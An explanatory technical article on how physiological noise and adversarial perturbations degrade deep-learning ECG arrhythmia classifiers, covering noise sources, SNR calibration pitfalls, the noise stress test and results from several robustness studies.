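# Physiological noise and adversarial perturbations in deep-learning ECG arrhythmia classifiers

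## ECG classifiers and the two kinds of disturbance

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors read it to diagnose arrhythmias, or disorders of the heart's rhythm. Watches, patches and implants now produce more recordings than clinicians can read, as Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. Researchers have therefore trained deep neural networks to read them.

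Deep-learning ECG classifiers can make mistakes when something disturbs the recording. Often the disturbance is physiological noise, which comes from the patient's own body. A tense muscle adds its electrical activity to the trace (muscle artefact), an electrode shifts on the skin and causes a voltage change that can resemble a heartbeat (electrode motion artefact), or breathing makes the trace drift slowly up and down (baseline wander). An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the recording that someone computes on purpose, using the network itself or its outputs, to make the network err while a human reader's diagnosis stays the same. Both kinds of disturbance give the network slightly wrong numbers and may lead to a wrong diagnosis, but one remedy may not work for both.

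### What a reader looks for in the trace

A healthy heartbeat appears on an ECG as a P wave, a QRS complex and a T wave, in that order. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, match each to an event in the heart. The small P wave appears when the atria (the upper chambers) depolarise, an electrical change that triggers contraction. The tall, narrow QRS complex appears when the ventricles (the lower chambers) depolarise, and the T wave appears when the ventricles return to their resting electrical state. The highest point of the QRS complex is usually the R peak, and the time from one R peak to the next is the RR interval, which is one second at 60 beats per minute.

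Readers can follow most of the research if they know two arrhythmias. One is atrial fibrillation, in which the atria fire chaotically. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines, quoted in Tom Wade MD's *Linking To The 2024 ESC Guidelines On Atrial Fibrillation*, say the ECG shows no discernible, regular P waves and RR intervals that follow no pattern. My EKG's teaching page *Atrial Fibrillation on the Electrocardiogram* adds that small, irregular "f waves" may appear in place of P waves, and that the QRS complexes usually stay narrow. Diagnosis therefore requires several beats, because an irregular rhythm can only be seen by comparing the intervals between them.

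A premature ventricular beat starts early, in the ventricles, and spreads through the muscle by a slow route. On the ECG, the QRS complex is early and wide, with no P wave leading into it and often a pause afterwards. This pattern is easy to imitate because it takes up only about a second of the trace, and a single jolt to an electrode can produce an early, wide deflection. The cardiologists who labelled the best-known ECG database had a code for an "isolated QRS-like artifact", according to the database directory of PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings.

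A P wave is often about a tenth as tall as an R peak, so rising noise usually hides the P waves long before it hides the R peaks.

### The task and the networks

A deep-learning classifier receives an ECG as a series of voltages sampled at a fixed rate. Each lead is one electrical view of the heart, and a 30-second recording at 300 samples per second has 9,000 numbers per lead. The standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, while a watch or handheld device usually records one.

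Some classifiers label every beat. Software first finds the R peaks and cuts out a piece of trace around each, and the network then assigns each piece to a class. *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification* (Prakash, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual five classes: non-ectopic beats (roughly, the ordinary ones), supraventricular ectopic beats, ventricular ectopic beats, fusion beats and unknown. Other classifiers label the whole recording, which suits atrial fibrillation better, and may give several labels at once, each with a probability. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a recording given a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation and a 60% probability of first-degree atrioventricular block, a conduction delay.

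Convolutional networks have been the dominant design for classifying ECGs, according to Wiedeman and Wang. A convolutional network slides short templates along the series of voltages. Each template is a list of weights, say 16, which at 300 samples per second covers about a twentieth of a second. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the voltages beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the trace has roughly the template's shape, such as a steep upstroke. The weights are learned in training. The next layer slides its own templates over the first layer's output, and because the network shortens the series between layers, deeper layers respond to whole beats and then to runs of beats. The last layer converts these responses into a probability for each class.

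A recurrent network works through the series in time order and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t it computes

hₜ = g(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the new input (a sample, or the features of a beat), hₜ₋₁ is the old state, training sets W, U and b, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The state after the fifth beat can thus still depend on when the first beat came, which is useful for judging whether a rhythm is regular. Over thousands of steps, though, the corrections that training sends backwards tend to shrink to almost nothing. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the state to keep, and Prakash and colleagues credit it with solving this problem.

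Many systems combine the two designs. *Convolutional neural network for classification of eight types of arrhythmia* describes one by T. M. Chen and colleagues, in which five convolutional layers pick out shapes and a recurrent layer then follows them over time.

Four public datasets supply most of the evidence in later sections:

- **MIT-BIH Arrhythmia** has 48 half-hour, two-lead recordings from 47 people, with about 110,000 labelled beats, as Moody and Mark (2005), in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, report.
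- **PhysioNet/CinC 2017**, from a contest at the Computing in Cardiology conference, has 12,186 short single-lead recordings that people made on a handheld device, 8,528 of them public. Clifford, Liu and colleagues, in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, sort them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noisy.
- **CPSC 2018**, from the China Physiological Signal Challenge, has 6,877 public 12-lead recordings in nine classes.
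- **PTB-XL** has 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead recordings from 18,869 patients, with 71 possible labels, in the release by Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022), *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. Older papers give 21,837, because later releases dropped duplicates.

The choice of dataset affects what a study can find. MIT-BIH has a label for every beat, but its recordings come from only 47 people. CinC 2017 has a "noisy" class, which complicates any experiment that adds noise, because the added noise can change a recording's correct label.

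### A disturbed recording as a sum

Voltages at an electrode add up, so a simple model covers both kinds of disturbance:

x' = x + n

In the additive model x' = x + n, x is the clean recording, n is the disturbance and x' is the network's input, each a series of the same length. The model fits muscle artefact and baseline wander well. It fits less well when an electrode comes off or the amplifier reaches its limit, because part of the heart's signal is then lost. One can still define n as x' − x, but n then depends on the lost signal.

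The two kinds of disturbance differ in where n comes from. Physiological noise comes from a distribution D that may depend on the patient, the device and the patient's activity, but not on the network's weights. An adversarial perturbation depends on the weights because the attacker takes the network f, the recording x and the correct label y, and looks for the n that makes the loss L(f(x + n), y) as large as possible. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker also accepts a size limit ε, for instance that no sample may change by more than ε. Without a limit, the easiest attack would be to replace the recording with someone else's.

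A test with physiological noise measures the expected loss over n drawn from D, while an adversarial test looks for the highest loss over every n within the size limit. For the same network and size limit, the highest loss is by definition at least as large as the expected loss. Physiological noise may still do more harm in practice, because it has no size limit and is often far larger than any perturbation an attacker would risk using.

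It is hard to tell the origin of the disturbance n from its appearance. Attackers can smooth a perturbation until it looks physiological, and Wiedeman and Wang warn that natural disturbances are not guaranteed to fall outside the directions that attackers exploit.

### Measuring the noise and the damage

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the clean signal with the power of the noise, power being the average of the squared voltage:

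SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels (dB), and a lower value means more noise. At 20 dB the noise has about a tenth of the signal's typical amplitude, and at 0 dB their amplitudes are equal.

An ECG is often still usable at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, because the signal's power is mostly in the QRS complexes, with a nearly flat line in between. If each QRS complex is a triangle 1 millivolt high and 0.08 seconds wide, occurring once a second, and the other waves are ignored, the average squared voltage is about 0.027, which gives a typical amplitude of 0.16 millivolts. Noise of that amplitude puts the recording at 0 dB, yet the R peaks are still about six times as high as the noise, while a P wave of 0.1 millivolts is lost in it. The same SNR can therefore be adequate for a diagnosis that depends on R peaks but not for one that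 depends on P waves. SNR also does not describe the shape of the noise, and a slow drift and a burst of muscle artefact can have equal power but very different effects.

For the damage to the classifier, plain accuracy misleads when one class dominates. Of the 8,528 public CinC 2017 recordings, 5,076 are normal, so a program that always outputs "normal" scores 60%. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's atrial fibrillation calls that are right) and recall (the share of real atrial fibrillation that it finds). For atrial fibrillation this works out as

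F1 = 2 × (correct calls) / (real cases + all calls)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The contest averaged the scores for normal, atrial fibrillation and other rhythm, and left out the noisy class. The program that always answers "normal" gets 0.75 for normal and zero for the other two, or 0.25 overall.

### Brittleness and lost information

A falling F1 score does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the network. Suppose a man in atrial fibrillation grips a handheld recorder too tightly. Muscle artefact obscures much of the signal, but the R peaks are still visible and their spacing follows no pattern. For a few seconds his hands relax, and no P waves are visible between beats. A cardiologist can still diagnose atrial fibrillation from this recording. The disturbance is therefore label-preserving, meaning that a competent reader would still give the original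 diagnosis. If the network classified the clean version correctly but now outputs "normal", the fault lies with the network. Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy from such failures, under a disturbance that leaves enough information for the correct diagnosis.

If the hands of a patient in atrial fibrillation shake so much that the artefact is as tall and sharp as the R peaks, nobody can find the beats. The patient is still in atrial fibrillation, but the recording no longer shows it, and a better network would not help much. The correct output is "unreadable". A study that keeps "atrial fibrillation" as the correct label will count that output as a miss, even though the noise destroyed the information needed to detect the arrhythmia.

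Database makers have had to decide when noise makes an ECG unreadable. In MIT-BIH, the cardiologists marked stretches of signal as clean or noisy, and used a separate code where extreme noise or signal loss made the ECG unreadable. The CinC 2017 organisers revised their labels during the contest after finding that some recordings with rhythm labels were virtually impossible to read by eye. The noisy class in the training set grew from 46 recordings to 284.

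Readers also disagree about how to label difficult recordings. Clifford and colleagues asked eight experts to relabel the 1,129 recordings on which the best algorithms disagreed most, with at least three experts on each. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.245, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. These were the hardest recordings in the set, so the figure is weak evidence about agreement on ordinary ones. But noise makes ordinary recordings harder to read, so "a competent reader" is a less reliable standard for the noisy recordings, where a noise experiment most needs it.

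Label preservation is easier to establish in adversarial studies, because the perturbations are designed to preserve the label and clinicians can check whether they do. Han and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 pairs, each an original ECG and its perturbed copy, and asked whether both belonged to the same class. On average, the clinicians said yes for 246.5 pairs. The same kind of perturbation changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. This is strong evidence that the network is brittle, though it would be stronger if the clinicians had diagnosed the perturbed copies without seeing the originals, since seeing both makes it easier to answer "same class".

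Han and colleagues suggest that people are more robust because they rely on coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations barely change. Physiological noise is often larger and can hide one of these features while leaving others readable. If it hides the P waves, a reader may still be sure that the rhythm is irregular but unable to tell whether it is atrial fibrillation, because other rhythms also have irregular RR intervals. The noise is then label-preserving for classifying the rhythm as regular or irregular, but it removes information needed to distinguish atrial fibrillation from other rhythms.

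## How physiological noise enters a recording and is simulated

Muscle artefact, electrode motion artefact and baseline wander damage different parts of an ECG because they have different sources and frequencies. As a rough rule, a wave that lasts d seconds has most of its energy below 1/d hertz (Hz, cycles per second). A P wave lasts about a tenth of a second, so most of its energy is below 10 Hz. *DR-net-Mamba* (Morel, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the slow waveforms after the QRS complex last 200 to 400 milliseconds and that most of the QRS complex's energy is below 40 Hz. By the same rule, most of the energy in those slow waveforms is below 5 Hz. When noise has the same frequencies as a heart wave, a simple filter cannot remove the noise and keep the wave.

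### Muscle, electrodes and drift

Muscle artefact can come from any tense muscle near an electrode. It looks like dense, jagged fuzz on the trace, with frequencies from roughly 20 Hz to several hundred hertz, so it overlaps the upper part of the QRS complex's frequency range and continues well above it. It lasts as long as the muscle is tense, perhaps a second while a patient turns over, or a whole recording if the patient is shivering.

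Muscle artefact easily hides the small P waves. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that noise often makes it hard to tell whether P waves are absent, as they are in atrial fibrillation. Faint muscle artefact may also look like the f waves of atrial fibrillation. A recording from a healthy person with a tense arm can therefore seem to show f waves in place of P waves. The RR intervals stay regular, though, so a reader who measures them has good reason to doubt atrial fibrillation.

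Electrode motion artefact starts where the electrode meets the skin. The metal, gel and skin hold a small voltage of their own, and pressing on the electrode or stretching the skin changes it. The change is often as brief as an ECG wave. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* calls this artefact the most troublesome kind of noise, because it can mimic ectopic beats and simple filters do not easily remove it.

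Electrode motion can also imitate an irregular rhythm. Soumma, Arefeen and Ghasemzadeh (2026) describe how software that detects R peaks can mistake a motion artifact for a beat, or miss a real beat that the artifact has distorted. If the heart beats once a second, a false peak 0.4 seconds after a real one splits an interval into 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and a missed beat joins two intervals into one of 2 seconds. After a few such errors, the measured RR intervals of a regular heartbeat can look as irregular as those of atrial fibrillation.

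Baseline wander comes from breathing and from movement of the body or the leads. Fifteen breaths a minute produce a drift of 0.25 Hz, and the usual filter against baseline wander removes everything below about 0.5 Hz, according to the teaching site Virtual Labs. Drift this slow barely changes the timing of the R peaks, but it tilts the ST segment, the nearly flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, where doctors look for signs of poor blood supply to the heart. If the drift swings 0.5 millivolts either side of its centre, the trace can climb by 0.08 millivolts in a tenth of a second, which is enough to be mistaken for an ST change. ST depression is not an arrhythmia, but the CPSC 2018 dataset includes it as a class, so a network trained on that dataset can mistake drift for ST depression.

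Powerline interference is equipment noise, not physiological noise. It comes from mains wiring and appears as a steady hum at 50 or 60 Hz. Because it occupies a narrow band, a filter can remove it with little harm to the ECG. Venton and Aston, in *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise*, removed only the frequencies from 49 to 51 Hz.

### Recording noise without a heartbeat

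Measuring the harm noise does requires the same heartbeats with and without it, because a program that fails on a noisy recording might also have failed on a clean recording of the same patient. Ordinary recordings do not provide both versions. In 1984, George Moody, Warren Muldrow and Roger Mark published a solution for the arrhythmia detectors of the time, called the noise stress test. They recorded noise separately and added it in measured amounts to clean ECGs whose beats were already labeled. As PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* explains, running the same program on both versions separates the effect of the noise from the program's other faults, and changing the amount of noise shows how performance falls as SNR decreases.

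Body noise was difficult to record without also recording the heartbeat. A lead measures the difference in voltage between two electrodes, so the heartbeat nearly vanishes if both electrodes sit where the heart's voltage is about the same. *CALVIN* (Muldrow, 1987) describes how the team placed electrodes on volunteers' arms and thighs and checked that no heartbeat was visible. The volunteers wore portable recorders, exercised vigorously and deliberately moved the electrodes. This produced about 25 hours of two-channel noise.

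The team then sorted the noise by eye into three types, picked out clear examples of each and joined them in random order, matching the slopes at the joins. PhysioNet now distributes three half-hour noise records: "bw" for baseline wander, "em" for electrode motion and "ma" for muscle artefact. (Some later papers expand "ma" as "motion artefact", among them Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*.)

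None of the three noise records contains only one kind of noise. Muldrow reports that the team had trouble finding electrode motion or muscle artefact without slow drift, so they accepted the mixture. The manual in PhysioNet's *WFDB Software Package 10.6.2* adds that "em" contains significant amounts of both baseline wander and muscle noise. If a classifier does worst on "em", the reason may be the false beats, the combination of three kinds of noise, or both.

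The database also includes twelve test recordings, made by adding "em" noise to two clean records from MIT-BIH Arrhythmia, numbers 118 and 119, at 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. After five clean minutes, two noisy minutes alternate with two clean ones, for about 13 noisy minutes in each half hour. The clean stretches show how quickly a program recovers from noise, which matters for a detector that adapts to the patient as it runs, but much less for a network that classifies each ten-second piece separately.

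Each test recording keeps the beat labels of the clean original, even where the noise makes the trace unreadable by eye. At −6 dB, some of the beats counted as errors may therefore be ones that nobody could have identified.

In his thesis, Muldrow compared how well a program and human experts could read a noisy ECG. He added electrode-motion ("em") noise to a tape from the American Heart Association's database and gave it to a detector called ARISTOTLE and to people experienced in reading noisy ECGs. At one noise level, ARISTOTLE found only 30% of the premature ventricular beats. The experts still found almost 90% when the noise was more than twice as strong. They relied mainly on timing and on patterns they had seen earlier in the recording, and paid less attention to the shapes of the beats. ARISTOTLE was not a deep network, and this was a single tape, so the results are weak evidence about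 today's classifiers. But they show that electrode motion can cause a program to miss most premature ventricular beats even when the trace still contains enough information to identify them.

### Scaling the noise, and two meanings of 5 dB

Recorded noise has whatever strength it had on the day, so an experimenter multiplies it by a factor a before adding it. Multiplying the noise by a multiplies its power by a². If Pₛ is the power of the clean signal and Pₙ the power of the unscaled noise, the target is

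SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Pₛ / (a² · Pₙ))

and solving for a gives

a = √(Pₛ / (Pₙ · 10^(SNR/10)))

For example, a clean ECG might have a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 200 microvolts (µV) and the noise 50 µV, with a target signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. The signal and noise powers are the squares of these amplitudes, 40,000 and 2,500 µV², and 5 dB is a power ratio of 10^0.5, or about 3.16. The noise is therefore multiplied by a = √(40,000 / (2,500 × 3.16)), or about 2.25, which gives it an RMS amplitude of about 112 µV.

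This calculation averages the signal's power over the whole trace, as most people would expect. PhysioNet's own noise-adding program, nst, does not. Its manual objects that the average depends on heart rate, since a faster heart fits more QRS complexes into each second, while a detector's chance of finding a QRS complex depends on how big the complex is. The program therefore measures the height of up to 300 normal QRS complexes from lowest to highest point, discards the largest and smallest 5%, averages the rest, squares the result and divides by 8. (A sine wave of that height would have exactly that power.)

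Suppose the QRS complexes in the example are 1,200 µV from lowest to highest point, a plausible height for a trace with an RMS amplitude of 200 µV. The two definitions then lead to very different recordings, both called "5 dB":

| Signal power taken from | Signal power (µV²) | Factor a | RMS of added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole trace | 40,000 | 2.25 | 112 µV |
| QRS height, as in nst | 180,000 | 4.77 | 239 µV |

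The noise amplitude in the nst version is more than twice that in the first recording, a difference of 6.5 dB. By the whole-trace formula, the nst version's SNR is −1.5 dB. A 100 µV P wave is nearly as tall as the typical noise amplitude in the first recording and less than half the typical noise amplitude in the nst version.

The gap between the two definitions is wider for slow drift. The nst program measures noise in one-second pieces and first subtracts each piece's average, because slow drift seldom affects beat detection. A pure 0.25 Hz drift changes so little within one second that this method captures less than a fifth of its power. This adds more than 7 dB to the gap, bringing it to about 14 dB. The method suits beat detectors but not a classifier that has to judge ST segments.

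Two studies can use the same noise record at the same stated SNR and still test very different amounts of noise, because they may calculate SNR differently. Morel and colleagues, for example, calculate it from the whole trace. The database's calibration has also changed. Moody (1992) explains in his notes on the first edition that the SNRs originally given for its test recordings were wrong. By the later definition, one recording had an SNR of 19.8 dB on one channel and 14.4 dB on the other. The second edition also removed drift below 0.05 Hz from the noise records.

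If the clean trace has a constant offset of 200 µV and the experimenter forgets to subtract it, the signal power in the example doubles, and the program adds 3 dB too much noise. Averaging over time can also hide a burst, because if all the noise in a ten-second recording falls within one second, an average signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB means −5 dB during that second.

Venton and colleagues scaled a mixture of all three noise types to between 5 and 10 dB, then applied the same factor to each type alone. This keeps the types in their recorded proportions, so they are not equally strong. In Muldrow's measurements, electrode motion had about 3.5 times the RMS amplitude of muscle artefact on one channel, or 11 dB more power. This design can show which noise record does more harm as recorded, but not which shape of noise is worse at equal strength.

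### How noisy recordings are in practice

Hospital recordings of patients lying still are fairly clean. Venton and Aston report a mean SNR of 18.5 dB, with a standard deviation of 6.1 dB, for 2,678 hospital 12-lead recordings. The estimate is probably too high. Venton and colleagues, working with the same recordings, had treated the filtered trace as the signal and what the filters removed as the noise. The filters removed drift, mains hum and frequencies above 150 Hz, so most of the muscle and electrode motion artefact would have been counted as signal.

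Other hospital data suggest that noise is common. PTB-XL flags recordings with baseline drift, static noise, burst noise or electrode problems. Morel and colleagues excluded the flagged recordings, which reduced the training set by 23%, from 17,418 recordings to 13,480. The flags do not give the SNR, and many of the flagged recordings may still be readable.

For their simulations, Morel and colleagues took ranges that an earlier study had recommended as clinically realistic: 0 to 5 dB for baseline wander, 5 to 10 dB for muscle artefact and 10 to 15 dB for electrode motion, plus a little random electronic noise at 20 to 25 dB. When independent noises occur together, their powers add:

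combined SNR = −10 · log₁₀(Σ 10^(−SNRₖ/10))

where SNRₖ is the SNR of noise type k alone. The middle of each range gives a combined SNR of about 1 dB, and the noisy ends give −1.5 dB. Compared with the hospital average of 18.5 dB, 1 dB means over 50 times as much noise power relative to the signal. Part of the gap comes from the narrow way of measuring the hospital noise, but a test at 1 dB still represents a bad recording and not a typical hospital one.

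Movement makes ECGs noisier. *Filters for the reduction of baseline wander and muscle artifact* (1992) reports that both kinds of noise are particularly troublesome in exercise tests. For wearable devices, Soumma and colleagues tested electrode motion artefact at six levels from −2 to 12 dB. They chose these levels for an experiment, so the levels do not show how often a watch or patch produces a 0 dB recording. That frequency also changes through the day, since one patch may record both a quiet night and a run.

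### What added noise leaves out

The most common objection to the noise stress test is that not all noise is additive. PhysioNet acknowledges this but says that most of the troublesome noise is. The exceptions are amplifier saturation and electrode detachment, which both lose part of the heart's signal. A detached electrode does so in every lead that uses it. When noise is simulated by adding it to a clean recording, the heartbeats are still present under the noise. In his notes on the second edition, Moody (1992) says that the 0 and −6 dB recordings sometimes exceeded the range of the usual 12-bit file format, so he stored them in a larger one. A recorder limited to 12 bits would have cut off those peaks.

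Leads also share electrodes. Lead I of a standard ECG is the left arm's voltage minus the right arm's, lead II is the left leg's minus the right arm's, and lead III is the left leg's minus the left arm's. Lead I plus lead III must therefore equal lead II. If the left-arm electrode shifts and its voltage rises by 0.3 millivolts, lead I rises by 0.3, lead III falls by 0.3, and lead II does not change. A cardiologist can spot the bad electrode from this pattern.

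Simulations often fail to reproduce the pattern of noise across leads. Morel and colleagues split each 12-lead recording into single leads and add noise to each one independently, so the three leads no longer add up. The nst program instead makes the noise too similar across leads. The noise records have only two channels, so with more than two leads the program reuses them, and the first and third leads get the same noise at different gains. By default it also gives every lead the same SNR, so a network has no cleaner lead to rely on. In Muldrow's recordings, electrode motion was 3.5 times as strong on one channel as on the other, and in its manual PhysioNet advises testing multichannel programs with unequal noise.

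Adding noise to an ECG also doesn't reproduce the effect of movement on the heart. The volunteers who produced the noise were exercising, but the test adds it to ECGs from other people, whose hearts did not speed up. In real life, the movement that shakes the electrodes also raises the heart rate, and in some patients it brings on ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). PhysioNet warns that dropping noisy stretches can therefore bias a test of an ischaemia detector. For the same reason, a simulated test may miss the recordings that matter most, in which a real change in the heart and a burst of noise occur together.

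Recorded noise is also scarce. Many studies draw on the same three half-hour records, and a network trained and tested on the same stretch of noise may only learn to recognise that stretch. Morel and colleagues avoid this by training on the first 15 minutes of each record and testing on the rest, but both parts still come from the same small recording project. *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings* describes a way to collect more. The method aligns a person's beats, calculates the median beat and subtracts it from the trace, leaving the noise of that particular device on any lead. PhysioNet also hosts recordings in which the noise and the heartbeat occurred together, including BUT QDB, which has 18 long single-lead recordings from 15 people going about their ordinary day.

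Results on simulated noise may not carry over to real recordings. In *Evaluating ECG Signal Quality Assessment Methods on Real-World Wearable Data*, Tabassum, Mummidi and colleagues tested methods for checking whether an ECG is good enough to read. The best one, a neural network, had an accuracy of 88.5% on MIT-BIH recordings with added noise, but 75% on a balanced set of real recordings from a 14-day patch. The two sets also differed in patients and devices, so noise may not explain the whole drop.

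## Convolutional classifiers under physiological noise

A convolutional network applies the same weights to noise as to the heartbeat, so noise can lead to a wrong diagnosis through three operations that many of these networks share: template matching, normalisation and pooling. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical small network with three blocks, each containing all three operations.

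### From a noisy trace to a wrong class

At each position along the trace, a template with weights w produces the sum w·x, where x is the stretch of trace beneath it. With noise n on the trace, the sum becomes

w·(x + n) = w·x + w·n

so the response to the noise adds to the response to the heartbeat. The size of w·n depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise has no pattern, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If it has the template's own shape, all the products are positive and add up. For a template of 16 weights, noise of matching shape produces a response √16, or four, times as large as the typical response to patternless noise of the same power. A template for the steep upstroke of a QRS complex therefore responds weakly to faint fuzz but strongly to an electrode jolt with a similar upstroke.

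The network then adds a fixed number, the bias, and usually replaces negative results with zero. A negative bias removes weak responses, so a little noise may have no effect. Stronger noise produces responses large enough to reach the next layer. This is one reason a network can keep its accuracy over a range of SNRs and then lose it quickly.

Max pooling, a common way to shorten the series, keeps the largest response in each short window and discards the rest. If a template for P waves produces responses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over a flat stretch of trace, max pooling keeps the 0.2. If noise raises that response to 0.9, max pooling passes the 0.9 to the deeper layers as strong evidence of a P wave that does not exist. The template's responses to patternless noise average zero, but the largest of four independent responses is on average about one standard deviation above zero, so max pooling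 turns noise that would have cancelled out into a steady false signal. Average pooling would reduce the false peak to 0.3, but it would also weaken the response to a real P wave.

Noise can make normalisation shrink the true waves. Many programs subtract a recording's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that tall and short traces become comparable. Noise increases the standard deviation. At 5 dB the noise has 0.32 times the signal's power, so the standard deviation rises by a factor of √1.32, or 1.15, and every true wave shrinks to 87% of its usual height. At 0 dB the waves shrink to 71%, and at −6 dB to 45%. Scaling by the highest and lowest values is more fragile, because one electrode spike three times as tall as the R peaks shrinks every wave to about a third. Batch normalisation, which works between layers, normally uses averages stored during training, so it does not adjust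 to a noisy recording, and the noise pushes responses outside the range for which the later layers learned their weights.

These effects combine when muscle artefact resembles f waves. Suppose a healthy person with a tense arm makes a recording at 5 dB. An f wave lasts very roughly 0.15 seconds, and a template of 16 samples at 300 samples per second covers about a third of that. At this scale an f wave is only a slope, and muscle artefact contains many slopes. Max pooling keeps the strongest slope in each window but discards the number of slopes, which would help distinguish fast muscle artefact from slower f waves. Normalisation has also shrunk the P waves by 13%, and the artefact has broken up their outlines. The last layers therefore get more evidence of f waves and less of P waves.

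The network may also give too little weight to the regular RR intervals. In clean training data, ripples between beats are a reliable sign of atrial fibrillation, so a network can score well by relying on them. The studies below measured final scores and did not trace errors through the layers, so they can support this account but cannot confirm each step.

### Every combination of clean and noisy data

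Venton and colleagues tested what happens when training and test recordings differ in noise. They used 2,678 ECGs in three classes: 976 with atrial fibrillation, 784 with ST depression and 918 normal. They filtered the ECGs to make a clean dataset, then made four noisy datasets by adding recorded baseline wander, electrode motion artefact, muscle artefact or a mixture of all three. The mixed-noise dataset had an SNR of 5 to 10 dB.

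The team used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with templates already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Because ResNet-50 takes images as input, they converted lead II of each ECG into two kinds of image. A scalogram shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attractor plots the voltage against delayed copies of itself, so the beats trace overlapping loops that preserve their shape but not the heart rate. The team kept the ImageNet templates and retrained only the end of the network. They used 75% of the ECGs for training, 5% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing, in five rotations.

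The macro F1 scores for the clean data and the mixture were:

| Training data | Test data | Scalograms | Attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| clean | noisy | about 0.1 lower | about 0.2 lower |
| noisy | noisy | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| noisy | clean | less than 0.05 lower | less than 0.05 lower |

Networks trained on clean data scored lower on noisy data, and most of this loss looks like brittleness. With scalograms, a network trained and tested on noisy data scored 0.77, only 0.02 below the clean result, so most of the information needed for the diagnosis was still in the images. The network trained on clean data lost about 0.1 on the same images, so roughly four-fifths of its loss came from the training and not from missing information. For attractors the share was about three-quarters. No clinician read the noisy ECGs, so this is indirect evidence that the noise preserved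 the labels.

The effect also depended on the type of noise. For networks trained on clean data, baseline wander lowered the score by less than 0.04, while muscle artefact and electrode motion artefact each lowered it about as much as the mixture did. The types had different SNRs, though, because the team used one scaling factor for all of them. If muscle artefact was weaker than electrode motion artefact, as in Muldrow's measurements, it did more harm relative to its power.

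The paper labels muscle artefact "motion artefact", so its conclusion that electrode movement and motion artefacts do the most damage refers to electrode movement and muscle activity.

The normal class had the largest drop in F1 score when the network had trained on clean data. This is consistent with the example of the tense arm, in which noise adds false signs of disease to a healthy trace. It does not prove that this happened, because an F1 score does not show which wrong class the network assigned.

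The experiment is also limited because templates learned from photographs may respond to noise differently from templates learned on ECGs. The choice of network also affected the result, as noise changed the scores of three other networks trained on photographs more than it changed ResNet-50's. One of them, AlexNet, scored higher on some noisy scalograms than on clean ones.

### Stronger noise, and noise from hospital recordings

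Venton and Aston used the same ECGs, with scalograms and ResNet-50, but varied the strength and source of the noise. In one set of tests, they added ambulatory noise from PhysioNet's noise database, recorded from moving volunteers, at SNRs of 10 to 15, 5 to 10 and 0 to 5 dB. In the other, they added noise that the filters had removed from the hospital ECGs, scaled up to the same three SNR ranges.

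With ambulatory noise at an SNR of 0 to 5 dB, the F1 score of the network trained on clean data fell by about 0.3, to about 0.5. Random guessing among three classes of similar size would score about 0.33, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. With the hospital noise at the same SNR, its F1 score fell by only about 0.1 and stayed above 0.7.

Venton and Aston offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that filters are imperfect, so traces of the hospital noise may have remained in the "clean" training data, and the network may have learned to cope with it. The second is that the two noises differ in kind, which is supported by the fact that networks trained on one did about as poorly on the other as the network trained on clean data.

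The hospital noise was probably also milder because it consisted mainly of drift, mains hum and frequencies above 150 Hz, which lie mostly outside the frequency range of the heart's waves. Drift had done little harm in the earlier experiment. At the same SNR, muscle artefact and electrode motion artefact hide more of the signal the network uses.

### A network that natural noise barely affected

Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, got a far more reassuring result with noise already in the recordings. They used all 1,514 PTB-XL recordings with atrial fibrillation and 2,000 normal ones. The classifier was a convolutional network with 12-lead input that another group had trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service.

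PTB-XL includes experts' notes on which leads are noisy and in what way. For each kind of noise, Bender and colleagues compared the network's accuracy on the flagged recordings with its average accuracy on 100 random samples of the same size from recordings without a noise flag:

| Noise flag | Flagged recordings | Accuracy with flag | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline drift | 305 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
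| static noise | 478 | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| burst noise | 156 | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| electrode problems | 6 | 100% | 96.3% |

Static and burst noise each lowered performance by about two percentage points, and baseline drift did not lower it. The drop from static noise is the more reliable result, at about three times the standard deviation of the random samples. The drop from burst noise is only about one and a half times that standard deviation, so it could be due to chance. Six recordings are too few to support any conclusion about electrode problems.

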